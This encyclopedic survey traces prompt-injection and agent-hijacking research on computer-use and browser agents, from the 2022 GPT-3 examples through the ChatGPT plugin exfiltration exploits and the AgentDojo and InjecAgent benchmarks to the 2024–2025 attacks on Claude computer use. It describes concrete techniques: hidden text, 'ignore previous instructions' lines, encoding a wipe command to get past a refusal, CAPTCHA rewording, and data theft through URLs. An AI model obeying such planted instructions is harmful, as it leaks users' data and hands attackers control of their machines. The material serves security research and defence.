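# Launches of computer-use and browser agents and the growth of agent security research

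## How computer-use and browser agents work and how content can hijack them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by taking in pictures of the screen and responding with clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent reads and acts on web pages to carry out a user's task, such as booking a table or sorting an inbox. Both run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. In October 2024 Anthropic, which develops Claude, released a public beta of computer use for developers. Over the next two years other companies released their own agents, some of them inside web browsers.

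Computer-use and browser agents read text written by strangers and sometimes follow instructions in it. Anthropic noted in its launch post, *Developing a computer use model*, that a screenshot from a machine connected to the internet may contain instructions from an attacker. Indirect prompt injection means placing such instructions in content that a model will read while it works for someone else. Agent hijacking occurs when the agent then uses the user's access to take actions the attacker chose. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the two terms as synonyms in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, but the distinction is useful because an agent can read a planted instruction and ignore it.

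### The agent loop

After the user sets a task, an agent works in a cycle. The software around the model sends it an observation, which is a screenshot or the text of a page. The model chooses an action, the software performs it, and the new state of the screen becomes the next observation.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, Claude controls a computer through the developer's own program. Claude sends a structured request, such as a left click at pixel 512, 742, and the program performs the click and returns the result. Claude has 17 such tools, including typing, scrolling, dragging and zooming in on small print. It can also request a short batch, such as a click, some typing and a fresh screenshot, which the program runs in order until something fails. The cycle ends when Claude answers without requesting a tool or reaches a limit the developer set. The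 user need not approve any of these steps. Because one batch can complete a whole transaction, Anthropic tells developers who want a human check to put it before each action rather than before each batch.

The model's input varies between agents. The browser agent in *SEAM* (2026), a study of harmful actions by computer-use agents, gets the current screenshot and the two before it, the page's address, a numbered list of the buttons and fields it can use, and the full text history of the session. It must reply with a single action in a fixed format.

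Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the loop down formally. Call the user's task x, the observation at step t oₜ, and the action aₜ. The history at step t is

hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ}

and the agent A picks its next action from that history: aₜ = A(hₜ). The task x occurs once, at the start. Everything the agent has since seen on the web sits in the same history, and after a few dozen steps that can easily be most of it.

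### One stream of text

The agent is vulnerable because, in this formula, the user's instruction and the page's content are both inputs to the same function. As Wang and colleagues point out, the agent has no reliable way to treat one as a command and the other only as data.

SQL injection is a similar problem that programmers have largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and a careless program runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database will never interpret the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be given such a guarantee. A model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling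 the screening system to approve it, that sentence influences the prediction just as the recruiter's instructions do. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. The article recommends limiting what the model can do, because this confusion may never go away.

Modern models receive their text in labelled sections, with one label for the user and another for the output of tools such as a web browser, and companies train the models to give the user's section more authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models' internal activations reflect these labels. They trained simple classifiers on the activations produced by identical text under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only how the model represents each label. When applied to injected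 text, the classifiers identified text that sounded like a user as the user's, even when it was labelled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Models do not reliably follow the labels. A model can still refuse an injection because it resembles attacks from its training, and Ye and colleagues think that present defences depend mostly on this recognition. That would explain why models do well against known attacks and badly against people who invent new ones. Companies also add other defences. Anthropic runs classifiers over the screenshots returned to Claude, and when they flag a likely injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic still tells developers in its documentation to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

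The attacker's text can come through anything the agent reads, including a product review, a calendar invitation, a shared document, or the description of a tool it may call.

### An email that asks for a file

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that fits the loop. A user asks an agent to review unread emails and summarise the key points. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains instructions for the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.

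Suppose four messages are unread and the attacker's is the third. The agent reads the first two, returning to the inbox after each, and then opens the third, as the task requires. Its history now contains a request from the user and a request from the attacker. If the model treats the email as material for the summary, it notes that someone is asking for tax documents and opens the fourth message. If it treats the email as an instruction, it searches the mailbox for the documents, clicks "forward", types the address and clicks "send". Agents also take these actions in legitimate tasks, and to the mail provider the email appears to have been sent by the user.

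The agent may then finish the summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built this kind of concealment into a public attack competition. In their inbox scenario, a fake marketing email instructs the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack counts only if the agent's final answer gives no sign of it. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in online shopping. Attacks on the user's interests succeeded in roughly half of their runs and mostly left the user's task intact, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed nothing.

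The attack on the tax documents would usually face another obstacle, because OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* urges users to read those requests carefully. It also advises against broad instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for the model to mistake a stranger's request for part of its task.

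### What a hijacked agent can reach

How much damage the email does depends on where the agent runs.

In a **separate virtual machine**, the agent has its own computer, simulated in software. Anthropic's reference version runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with a Linux desktop, Firefox and office programs. A hijacked agent can reach the files in the container, whatever part of the internet the developer has left open, and any account whose password the developer has supplied. The inbox task requires a login, and isolation does not protect an account the agent is already logged in to, though it does protect the user's computer. Isolation helps most against a different injection that CAISI tested, which told the agent to download a program from an unknown address and run it. This could give the attacker control of the computer if the agent were running on the user's real machine,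 but in a disposable container the attacker would control the container instead.

A **remote browser run by the vendor** loads web pages on the vendor's servers while the user watches remotely. The agent can't reach the user's local files or sessions that are open only in the user's own browser. It can act as the user only on sites where the user has signed in through the remote browser, but signing in to email there still exposes the whole mailbox.

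A hijacked agent has the most access without being given a password when it runs in the **user's own logged-in browser**. OpenAI describes the agent in its Atlas browser as acting "inside your browser, just as you would", and says a successful attack could make it forward a sensitive email, send money, or edit or delete files in the cloud. The browser's same-origin policy, which stops one website's code from reading another's data, offers little protection when the agent itself moves between sites. Atlas has a logged-out mode that removes most of this access, and OpenAI recommends it for tasks that don't need an account.

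The same product name can refer to agents that run in different places. In the developer documentation, "computer use" means operating a container or virtual machine. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it means operating the user's actual desktop and the apps the user has approved, and Anthropic warns there that "the trust boundary is different".

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack or defence as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on many things besides the model. Claude Opus 4.5 has undergone several tests, including the competition, Anthropic's own browser test, and a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported.

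| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Successes out of all attempts by participants | 0.5% |
| Browser test, new safeguards on (Anthropic) | Successes out of all attacks the model met | 1.4% |
| Browser test, model alone (Anthropic) | The same | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | Success of a single strong attack | 4.7% |
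| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | Success within 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |

All six can be true at once. The competition's success rate is calculated over all attempts, including clumsy first tries, and an attack did not count as a success if the agent's answer gave it away. But participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger, information real attackers would seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore read their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

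Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance that an attack succeeds at least once. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1% and 392 attempts, that chance is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses 392 because a published study of two ways to get a chatbot to break its own rules judged one method by the best of 392 responses and the other by a single response. The study concluded that the first method was more effective.

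Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. Under it, Opus 4.5's 4.7% attack success rate would rise to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, well above the 63% that Gray Swan found. Presumably some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, so extra attempts on the hard ones rarely succeed. CAISI saw a similar pattern in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. Making 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

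The quality of the attacks can matter even more, so a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of safety. In the same work, CAISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can make equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of the outcomes correctly for each. The judge misses more failures than it wrongly reports for one system and does the opposite for the other, so it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%.

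The type of interface changes the result even when the model and the company running the tests are the same. In figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate was 0% in a coding environment after 200 attempts, but 78.6% when the agent worked through a graphical interface without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Comparing companies is harder still. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of use with Opus 4.8, OpenAI published one for GPT-5.5, and Google published none for Gemini 3. The safest comparisons are within a single test, such as the drop from 8.0% to 1.4% when Anthropic added its new safeguards to the same model.

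### Anticipated or followed

Launches of these agents and research on attacking them increased over the same period, which doesn't by itself show that one caused the other. Working out which influenced which requires definitions that can be checked against dates and documents.

Research *anticipated* a product if it was published before the product's launch and reported the same kind of attack on a comparable system. General warnings and unpublished company tests don't count. Research *followed* a product if it targeted the product or based its threat model on it. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can control, what the attacker wants and what the defender is assumed to do. A paper published after a launch neither anticipated nor followed the product if it attacked a system built for the study, under assumptions from earlier papers.

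Research can anticipate one part of an attack without the others. The mechanism is how the attacker's text gains control, the setting is where the agent runs and what it can reach, and the consequence is what the attacker gains. Suppose a paper shows that instructions hidden in a web page can make a chatbot give a false summary. The paper anticipates the mechanism of the attack in which the agent forwards the tax documents. It does not anticipate the setting, because the chatbot had no access to a mailbox, or the consequence, because the attacker received no data.

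CAISI's January 2025 tests show why the parts need separate treatment. They targeted a model that Anthropic had released three months earlier, so by this definition they followed its release. But they ran in AgentDojo, a test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich, where the agent calls simulated tools for email, travel, Slack and banking. The tests did not give the model a mouse or a screen, although it had just learned to use them.

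## Attacks on agents published before October 2024

By the time Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024, researchers had been attacking language models with planted text for two years. They had developed many of the methods that later worked against agents and had tried some on products with real users and accounts.

### Naming prompt injection

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, followed an instruction in the text it was processing instead of doing its task. In one, the model was asked to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence began by telling it to ignore its directions, and it printed "Haha pwned!!" instead. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security exploit and proposed the name prompt injection. Developers were building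 products by joining their own instructions and other people's text into a single string, so anyone who supplied the text could also supply instructions.

Within days, attackers had a live target, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its original instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. In these attacks, the attacker wrote to the model directly and mainly harmed the company that ran it.

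The first defences did badly. Goodside suggested passing the untrusted text to the model as a quoted string, but Brian Mastenbrook found an injection that seemed to get through anyway. Others proposed using a second model to detect attacks. Marco Buono got past such a detector by adding a line that told it to report that nothing had happened. Willison at first hoped for something like the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection. Four days after naming the problem, he admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he had no idea how to beat it reliably, and by April 2023 he thought the parameterised approach might be impossible with current language models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published much the same view more than two years later.

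### Instructions left for someone else's model

In *More than you've asked for* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the form of prompt injection that matters for agents, in which the attacker never prompts the model directly. They named it indirect prompt injection.

The paper is better known by its later title, *Not what you've signed up for*. Its two versions describe attacks on different systems. For the first version, Greshake and colleagues built their own chat application from LangChain, an open-source library, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model. Depending on the demonstration, the application could search, read the page the user had open, look through an address book or send email. The tools all returned prepared content, and none could reach a real system. Greshake and colleagues said they couldn't check whether real products were vulnerable.

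Even so, the demonstrations included many kinds of attack that appeared later. In one, a user asked about Albert Einstein and the application retrieved a mock Wikipedia article containing an invisible comment. The comment took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens the model was reading. It made the model search for a keyword, which returned a second, longer set of instructions from the attacker. Another injection wrote itself into the application's long-term memory and took effect again after a reset. In a third demonstration, an email contained instructions to send copies of itself to everyone in the user's address book, so that it could spread to other people's models.

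Most of these injections had harmless effects, such as making the model talk like a pirate, and the model often stopped pursuing the attacker's goal. An injection telling the model to persuade the user to reveal their real name worked poorly until Greshake and colleagues made the model repeat the injected command in its replies.

The first version attacked one live product, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. A comment planted in one file changed the code Copilot suggested in another file open beside it. The effect was much weaker in larger programs.

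The better-known target was Bing Chat, which Microsoft had announced on 7 February 2023. The first version of the paper mentions it only as a warning. Bing Chat had found a user's critical post about it and become hostile to that user, and Greshake and colleagues asked what someone could do on purpose. The team attacked Bing Chat soon afterwards. Sahar Abdelnabi explained in an interview on The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.8.23* (2023) that they ran the simulated attacks first and repeated many of them on Bing Chat once they had access.

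On 1 March, Willison (2023) linked to a demonstration of an attack on Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser if the user allowed it. Text in font size zero on the page made Bing Chat try to trick the user into revealing personal information and pass it to the attacker, even if the user hadn't asked about the page.

The later version of the paper added more attacks on Bing Chat, including one that made it deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Greshake and colleagues ran the attacks on local files so that no other user would encounter the injections, and they reported the problem to Microsoft and OpenAI. They gave no success rates but noted that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. The founding work on indirect injection had thus moved from a home-made system to a commercial product within weeks. The worst Bing Chat could do was mislead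 or manipulate its user, since it had no access to the user's mailbox or files.

### ChatGPT plugins

ChatGPT plugins were small services, mostly made by other companies, that let ChatGPT fetch web pages, search for flights or act in a user's accounts elsewhere. OpenAI introduced them in March 2023, and the public release began on 12 May, according to Losey (2023), in *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4*.

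The security researcher Johann Rehberger had a working prompt injection within days. He added instructions to the end of a YouTube video's transcript, and ChatGPT followed them when a user asked the VoxScript plugin to summarize the video. Willison (2023) had not come across an injection through a ChatGPT plugin before.

Rehberger then found that text on a web page could make ChatGPT call a different plugin from the one that had fetched the page. At first this only triggered a flight search. A journalist reproduced it for the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* by adding a sentence to a copy of one of the site's articles. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly and then began planning a trip to Hawaii.

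The next demonstration, which Willison (2023) reported on 19 May, stole email. It needed two plugins. WebPilot fetched web pages, and Zapier, a service for connecting applications, could read the user's Gmail. Rehberger's blog set out the steps in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to visit a page that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. ChatGPT follows them and uses Zapier to retrieve the latest email.
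3. It summarises the email in 20 words and adds the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
4. It uses WebPilot to load that address, which delivers the summary to the attacker.

The injected text included instructions for ChatGPT to print nothing from the page and not to ask for permission. The attack closely resembled the tax-document attack that OpenAI described for its Atlas browser in 2025, with the same mechanism and consequence and much of the same setting. The agent read a stranger's text, used the access the user had granted it to a real account, and sent out private data.

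Zapier responded by requiring users to confirm such actions while logged in to Zapier. A confirmation inside the chat would not have been enough, because an injection could tell ChatGPT to click the link.

OpenAI was slower, and Rehberger got little response after contacting it at least four times. Its policy was to reject plugins from its store if they acted without the user's confirmation, but he found that it wasn't enforcing this. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* he counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, the standard way for a user to give one service access to an account on another. He tested a few of those 51 and found more plugins that an injection could misuse. Through one called Chat with Code, a malicious web page could make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public.

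Then a Reddit user described a conversation in which ChatGPT had posted an issue to GitHub by itself, apparently by accident. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* recounts that the story reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers, and that OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin a few hours later. Other plugins with the same weakness remained available.

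A related flaw took longer to fix. Chatbots can display images from the web, which the user's browser loads by requesting each image's address. If an injection makes the model write an image address that contains private text, the request sends that text to whoever runs the server. According to Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, Rehberger reported this to OpenAI on 9 April 2023 and OpenAI classed it as "won't fix". Later that year OpenAI began checking image addresses before displaying the images, at first only in the web version, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. By June 2024 Willison (2024) had listed other products with the same flaw, including Google Bard, Amazon Q and GitHub Copilot Chat. GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from loading images from untrusted sites, which blocked one way of leaking data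 but did not make the model better at ignoring injections.

### When the plugin is the attacker

All of these attacks used a malicious web page and a legitimate plugin. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) also considered malicious plugins in *LLM Platform Security*, first released in September 2023. They worked out how users, plugins and the company running the chatbot could attack one another, then looked for signs of these attacks in 268 plugins from OpenAI's store.

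Each ChatGPT plugin came with a description of what it did and when to use it. ChatGPT loaded the descriptions of all enabled plugins into the conversation, so a plugin's maker could put instructions there. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to reply in English. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if they wrote in another language and never used the plugin. Expedia's description included an instruction to use its plugin for any travel question, and ChatGPT did so with two competing travel plugins enabled.

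Neither company may have meant any harm, and Iqbal and colleagues make the same caveat about their findings in general. But this is how tool poisoning works: instructions to a model are hidden in a tool's description. Researchers rediscovered the technique in 2025 as an attack on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic released in November 2024. Iqbal and colleagues had described it 14 months before that release. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform.

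### Counting successes on live products

Rehberger's demonstrations proved that an attack could work but gave little evidence of how often attacks would succeed. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *WIPI* in February 2024, mostly on the same kind of live product. They attacked seven web-browsing plugins for ChatGPT, eight custom versions of ChatGPT with web access and three open-source models that they connected to the web themselves. The attacker controlled only a web page.

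A plain injection often failed. The plugin cut long pages short, so text planted in the middle or at the end never reached the model. When the text did reach it, ChatGPT sometimes summarised it as part of the article, noticed that it didn't belong there, or asked the user to confirm. Wu and colleagues designed their template to avoid these failures. They put the instructions at the top of the page in a font too small to see, told the model to ignore earlier instructions, and repeated everything several times. To get past the confirmation, they wrote the user's consent into the page, and ChatGPT accepted it without checking where it came from.

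The researchers placed ten different instructions in copies of four real web pages and tried each combination five times per plugin, for a total of 1,400 attempts. The attacks succeeded 93.86% of the time against the plugins, 90.94% against the custom versions of ChatGPT and every time against the open-source models.

These figures overstate the danger somewhat. Five of the ten instructions were harmless requests, such as acting as a Linux terminal or a translator. The other five, such as summarising the chat history or promoting a phishing site, were closer to real attacks, but none used the user's accounts. The instruction that sent ChatGPT to another website had the lowest success rate against the plugins, at about 63%. In the main tests, the user entered only a web address, so the injection did not have to override a user's request. When Wu and colleagues added a request for a summary,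 the success rate on four plugins was still between 85.5% and 93%.

### Benchmarks with simulated tools

In 2024 other researchers began building test sets that anyone could run on a new model. This made results comparable, but the tests used simulations instead of the actual products.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, March 2024) was the first benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents with tools. It pairs each of 17 user requests, such as looking up reviews of a dentist, with each of 62 attacker instructions, such as unlocking the front door or emailing out medical records, for a total of 1,054 test cases. The attacker controls some of the content that the tool returns, which in the dentist example is the text of a review.

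Each test covers only part of a task. It starts after the agent has called the right tool, gives the agent the poisoned result, and records what it does next. The attack counts as a success if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted. Attacks that steal data have a second step, in which GPT-4 makes up the stolen data and the agent must send it for the attack to succeed.

An agent built on GPT-4 with written instructions for using tools followed the attacker's instructions in 24% of cases. That rose to 47% when Zhan and colleagues put a line before the attacker's instructions that began "IMPORTANT!!!" and told the model to ignore all previous instructions. For a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools, the rates were only 6.6% without the line and 7.1% with it. Results for the same family of model therefore varied widely with how the developer connected it to its tools.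 Whenever the trained version retrieved the user's data, it then sent the data to the attacker.

The extra sentence cut the attack success rate against Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, from 11.4% to 3.4%, while raising it for the other agents. Zhan and colleagues suggest that such an obvious attack made the model more cautious. Ye and colleagues explain the resistance of much newer models in the same way.

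Zhan and colleagues cited several of Rehberger's plugin attacks as real cases of indirect injection. To that extent, their benchmark also followed a product, though it didn't test plugins.

Three months later, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the most artificial part of this design by making agents choose their own tools and finish the user's task. Its four simulated environments have 74 tools in total. Sending an email or making a payment changes the simulated data, and a fixed program then checks whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Other researchers had used a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

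The attacker controls the kinds of text that outsiders could plausibly write, such as an incoming email. There are 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which Debenedetti and colleagues paired only within the same environment:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security test cases

The tasks are for an office suite, Slack, travel and banking. One goal in the office suite is to send the user's Facebook security code to the attacker.

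The main attack was a note telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a separate injection detector reduced this to 8%. Attacks rarely worked when the attacker's goal was obviously sensitive, such as obtaining a security code.

More capable models were generally easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a weak model may obey the injection but fail to carry it out. The best models of the time solved less than 66% of the user tasks even with no attacker present, so some of the attacks counted in these figures failed because the model wasn't capable enough to complete them. A low attack success rate from 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how the same attack would do against an agent that can complete the attacker's task.

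AgentDojo has remained in use longer than the models it first tested. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo had by then grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks.

### Pictures and web forms

AgentDojo and InjecAgent gave their agents text, but computer-use agents look at a screen. In June 2024, Chen Henry Wu and colleagues studied attacks through images in a paper now called *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They targeted research agents that shopped and browsed on simulated websites using models that could process images, such as GPT-4V. The attacker altered the pixels of one image, such as a product photo, so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The aim was to make the agent pursue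 the attacker's goal, such as choosing that product whatever the user had asked for. This worked best when the agent relied on a separate program to describe images in words, because the attacker could tune the image against a copy of that program. It was harder when the main model looked at the image itself.

In September Liao and colleagues published *EIA*, short for environmental injection attack. They tested the attack on SeeAct, a research agent that also ran on GPT-4V, using saved copies of real websites. The attacker could change a page's code and added invisible form fields next to the genuine ones to collect personal details that the user had given the agent to enter, such as a name or an address. SeeAct often typed these details into the attacker's field. The agent was doing what its user had asked but in the wrong place, so a rule against obeying anyone other than the user would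 not obviously have helped.

*AdvWeb*, by Xu and colleagues, appeared in October 2024, the same month as Claude's computer use. They used the target agent's successes and failures to train a model to write hidden text for web pages. The text made the agent take a different action from the one requested, such as buying shares in the wrong company. The paper came out too close to the launch of Anthropic's product to serve as a warning about it. It also wasn't a response to the launch, because the attack again targeted SeeAct.

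### What was still untested

By October 2024, published research had shown that a web page could take over a model, that the text used to do so could be invisible, that a model could accept written consent in place of the user's, and that a web address could carry data out. None of these findings depended on a particular product. The published evidence supporting Anthropic's launch warning about screenshots went back 20 months.

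The evidence came from demonstrations and benchmarks, with little overlap between the two. Rehberger demonstrated single attacks on real accounts and recorded how the companies responded. Success rates came only from the benchmarks, which used simulated mailboxes and bank accounts and mostly tested models without the protections a company puts around them. For example, Zapier's confirmation step would have stopped the email theft without changing the model, but InjecAgent would still have counted the attack as a success as soon as the model called the tool.

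InjecAgent and AgentDojo also left out attacks through tool descriptions, although Iqbal and colleagues had found the method in a real plugin store. Both benchmarks put the attacker's text only in what the tools returned and treated the descriptions as trustworthy.

The attacks in the benchmarks were also fairly simple. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed sentence to strengthen their injections, which they listed as a limitation. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at a specific model, but they supplied only generic ones. A few months later, CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that targeted attacks could achieve much more.

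None of these researchers had attacked an agent that operated a whole computer. The research agents that used screenshots worked only within web pages, and the plugins had no screen. An agent with a mouse and a desktop can download a file and run it, which neither the plugin attacks nor the benchmarks had tested.

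## Claude computer use and Claude for Chrome

Two security researchers published working attacks on Anthropic's computer-use beta within three days of its launch on 22 October 2024. Academic groups then measured how often such attacks succeeded. In August 2025, Anthropic published success rates for attacks on its new browser extension.

### The October 2024 beta

Anthropic released computer use with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. For safety reasons, it had kept the model off the internet during training, so Claude had not practised on the open web before release. Claude had to learn to count pixels accurately to place the cursor. The skill carried over to unfamiliar software faster than Anthropic expected, and Claude would retry a task when it got stuck.

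Claude failed most tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a real operating system. It scored 14.9%, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model working from screenshots, while people generally score 70–75%. Claude could not yet drag or zoom, and because it saw the screen as a series of still images, it could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic was filming its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it stopped working on a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

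Anthropic released the skill in this state because it considered the stakes still low. It rated the model at AI Safety Level 2 on its own scale, where higher levels call for stricter safeguards. It thought dealing with the safety problems of computer use at that stage was better than adding the skill later to a more dangerous model.

The launch post mentioned prompt injection as a possibility. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, warned more bluntly that in some circumstances "Claude will follow commands found in content" even against the user's instructions. It advised developers to restrict Claude to a list of approved websites, keep it away from sensitive data, and have a person confirm decisions with real consequences. Developers who built products on computer use were also supposed to tell their users about the risks and get their consent. Willison noted on launch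 day that the warning appeared in a big red box in both the documentation and the instructions for Anthropic's reference program. Anthropic's documentation still included the warning in almost the same words in 2026.

Anthropic had done some training against prompt injection, and the model card, a document describing the new models and their tests, reported better resistance to it. However, the passage on this, which Willison (2024) quoted the next day, defined prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user, the original form of the attack from 2022. The improvement it described was in recognising adversarial prompts from users. For computer use, where the danger comes from third parties, the card recommended precautions such as a dedicated virtual machine.

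### The first attacks

*Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024), published on 24 October for the security company HiddenLayer, describes the first of the two attacks. Martin ran Anthropic's container and asked Claude to open a PDF in the home folder and follow its instructions to set up some software. The PDF also contained a command that deletes every file on the system.

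Claude identified the command as dangerous and stopped. Martin reasoned that this refusal depended on Claude identifying what the command did and judging that it shouldn't run dangerous commands, so Martin disguised the command with two simple encodings and added a note that the machine was a virtual environment for security testing. This time Claude decoded the command, ran it and wiped the container's file system. The post ends by recommending HiddenLayer's own product for detecting injections, but the demonstration used no unusual techniques.

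In this attack, the user had asked Claude to follow instructions in a document. A rule that only the user may give orders would not have been enough, because Claude still had to judge which of the document's instructions were part of the set-up. The same problem arises in the largest of the academic tests.

Johann Rehberger, who had attacked ChatGPT's plugins in 2023, wanted to see whether a web page could give him control of the whole machine. According to Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, he set up a command-and-control server, which attackers use to direct infected computers, and made a small program to connect a machine to it. He then put the program on a website with text addressed to Claude.

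Rehberger's first versions of the page told Claude to fetch the program from the terminal. Claude ran a terminal command from the page on the first attempt, but it objected to downloading files from an untrusted address. Rehberger then used an approach a scammer might try on a person, a page with one sentence asking the computer to download and launch a "Support Tool". Claude clicked the link in Firefox. When it could not find the file in the download folder, it searched the disk, made the file executable, and ran it. The machine connected to Rehberger's server, and he could then run commands on the machine.

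Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, linked to the attack on 25 October, noting that Anthropic had specifically warned of it and that it was "still somewhat jarring" to see how easy it was. The mechanism was old by then, but the consequence was new. Rehberger's worst plugin attacks had exposed an email or a user's private code, whereas this one gave the attacker access to everything on the machine and everything the machine could reach. Claude also worked out how to find the file and make it run, which the page did not explain.

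Neither demonstration included a count of failures, and both ran in containers that held nothing valuable. They are proofs of concept for the kind of harm that the 2024 benchmarks did not cover.

Rehberger returned to computer use at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, using a scam that criminals already used against people. In a ClickFix attack, a web page displays a message that something is broken or that visitors must prove they are human. Clicking a button silently copies a command to the clipboard, and the page then shows instructions for opening a terminal and pasting the command. Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* describes how he rebuilt such a page for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a picture of the terminal icon for Claude to find and click.

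The attack mostly worked, but Claude sometimes refused. Rehberger suspected that it took the page for a CAPTCHA, a test to keep out bots, which Anthropic had trained it to leave to the user. After he changed the question from "Are you a Human?" to "Are you a Computer?" and gave the button a more neutral label, the refusals almost disappeared. If his guess is right, Claude refused because the page looked like a CAPTCHA, not because it objected to running a stranger's command. Claude could also paste the command from the clipboard without reading it first, so a check on the text of the page might find nothing dangerous.

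### Pop-ups

In the academic paper *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (November 2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang added fake pop-up windows to the screenshots of agents working on 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy tasks on simulated websites. The pop-ups contained a phrase echoing the user's request, an instruction to click at certain coordinates, and something resembling an OK button. Some agents also received a text description of the screen, where the researchers inserted the same message.

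The researchers measured attack success as the share of steps with a pop-up on screen in which the agent clicked it. The mean across five models and three set-ups was 86%. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked in 96.0% of these steps when it worked from desktop screenshots alone and in 76.8% on the websites. The researchers discarded the clicks, but they still used up the agents' steps. With pop-ups on screen, no model completed more than 10% of the desktop tasks.

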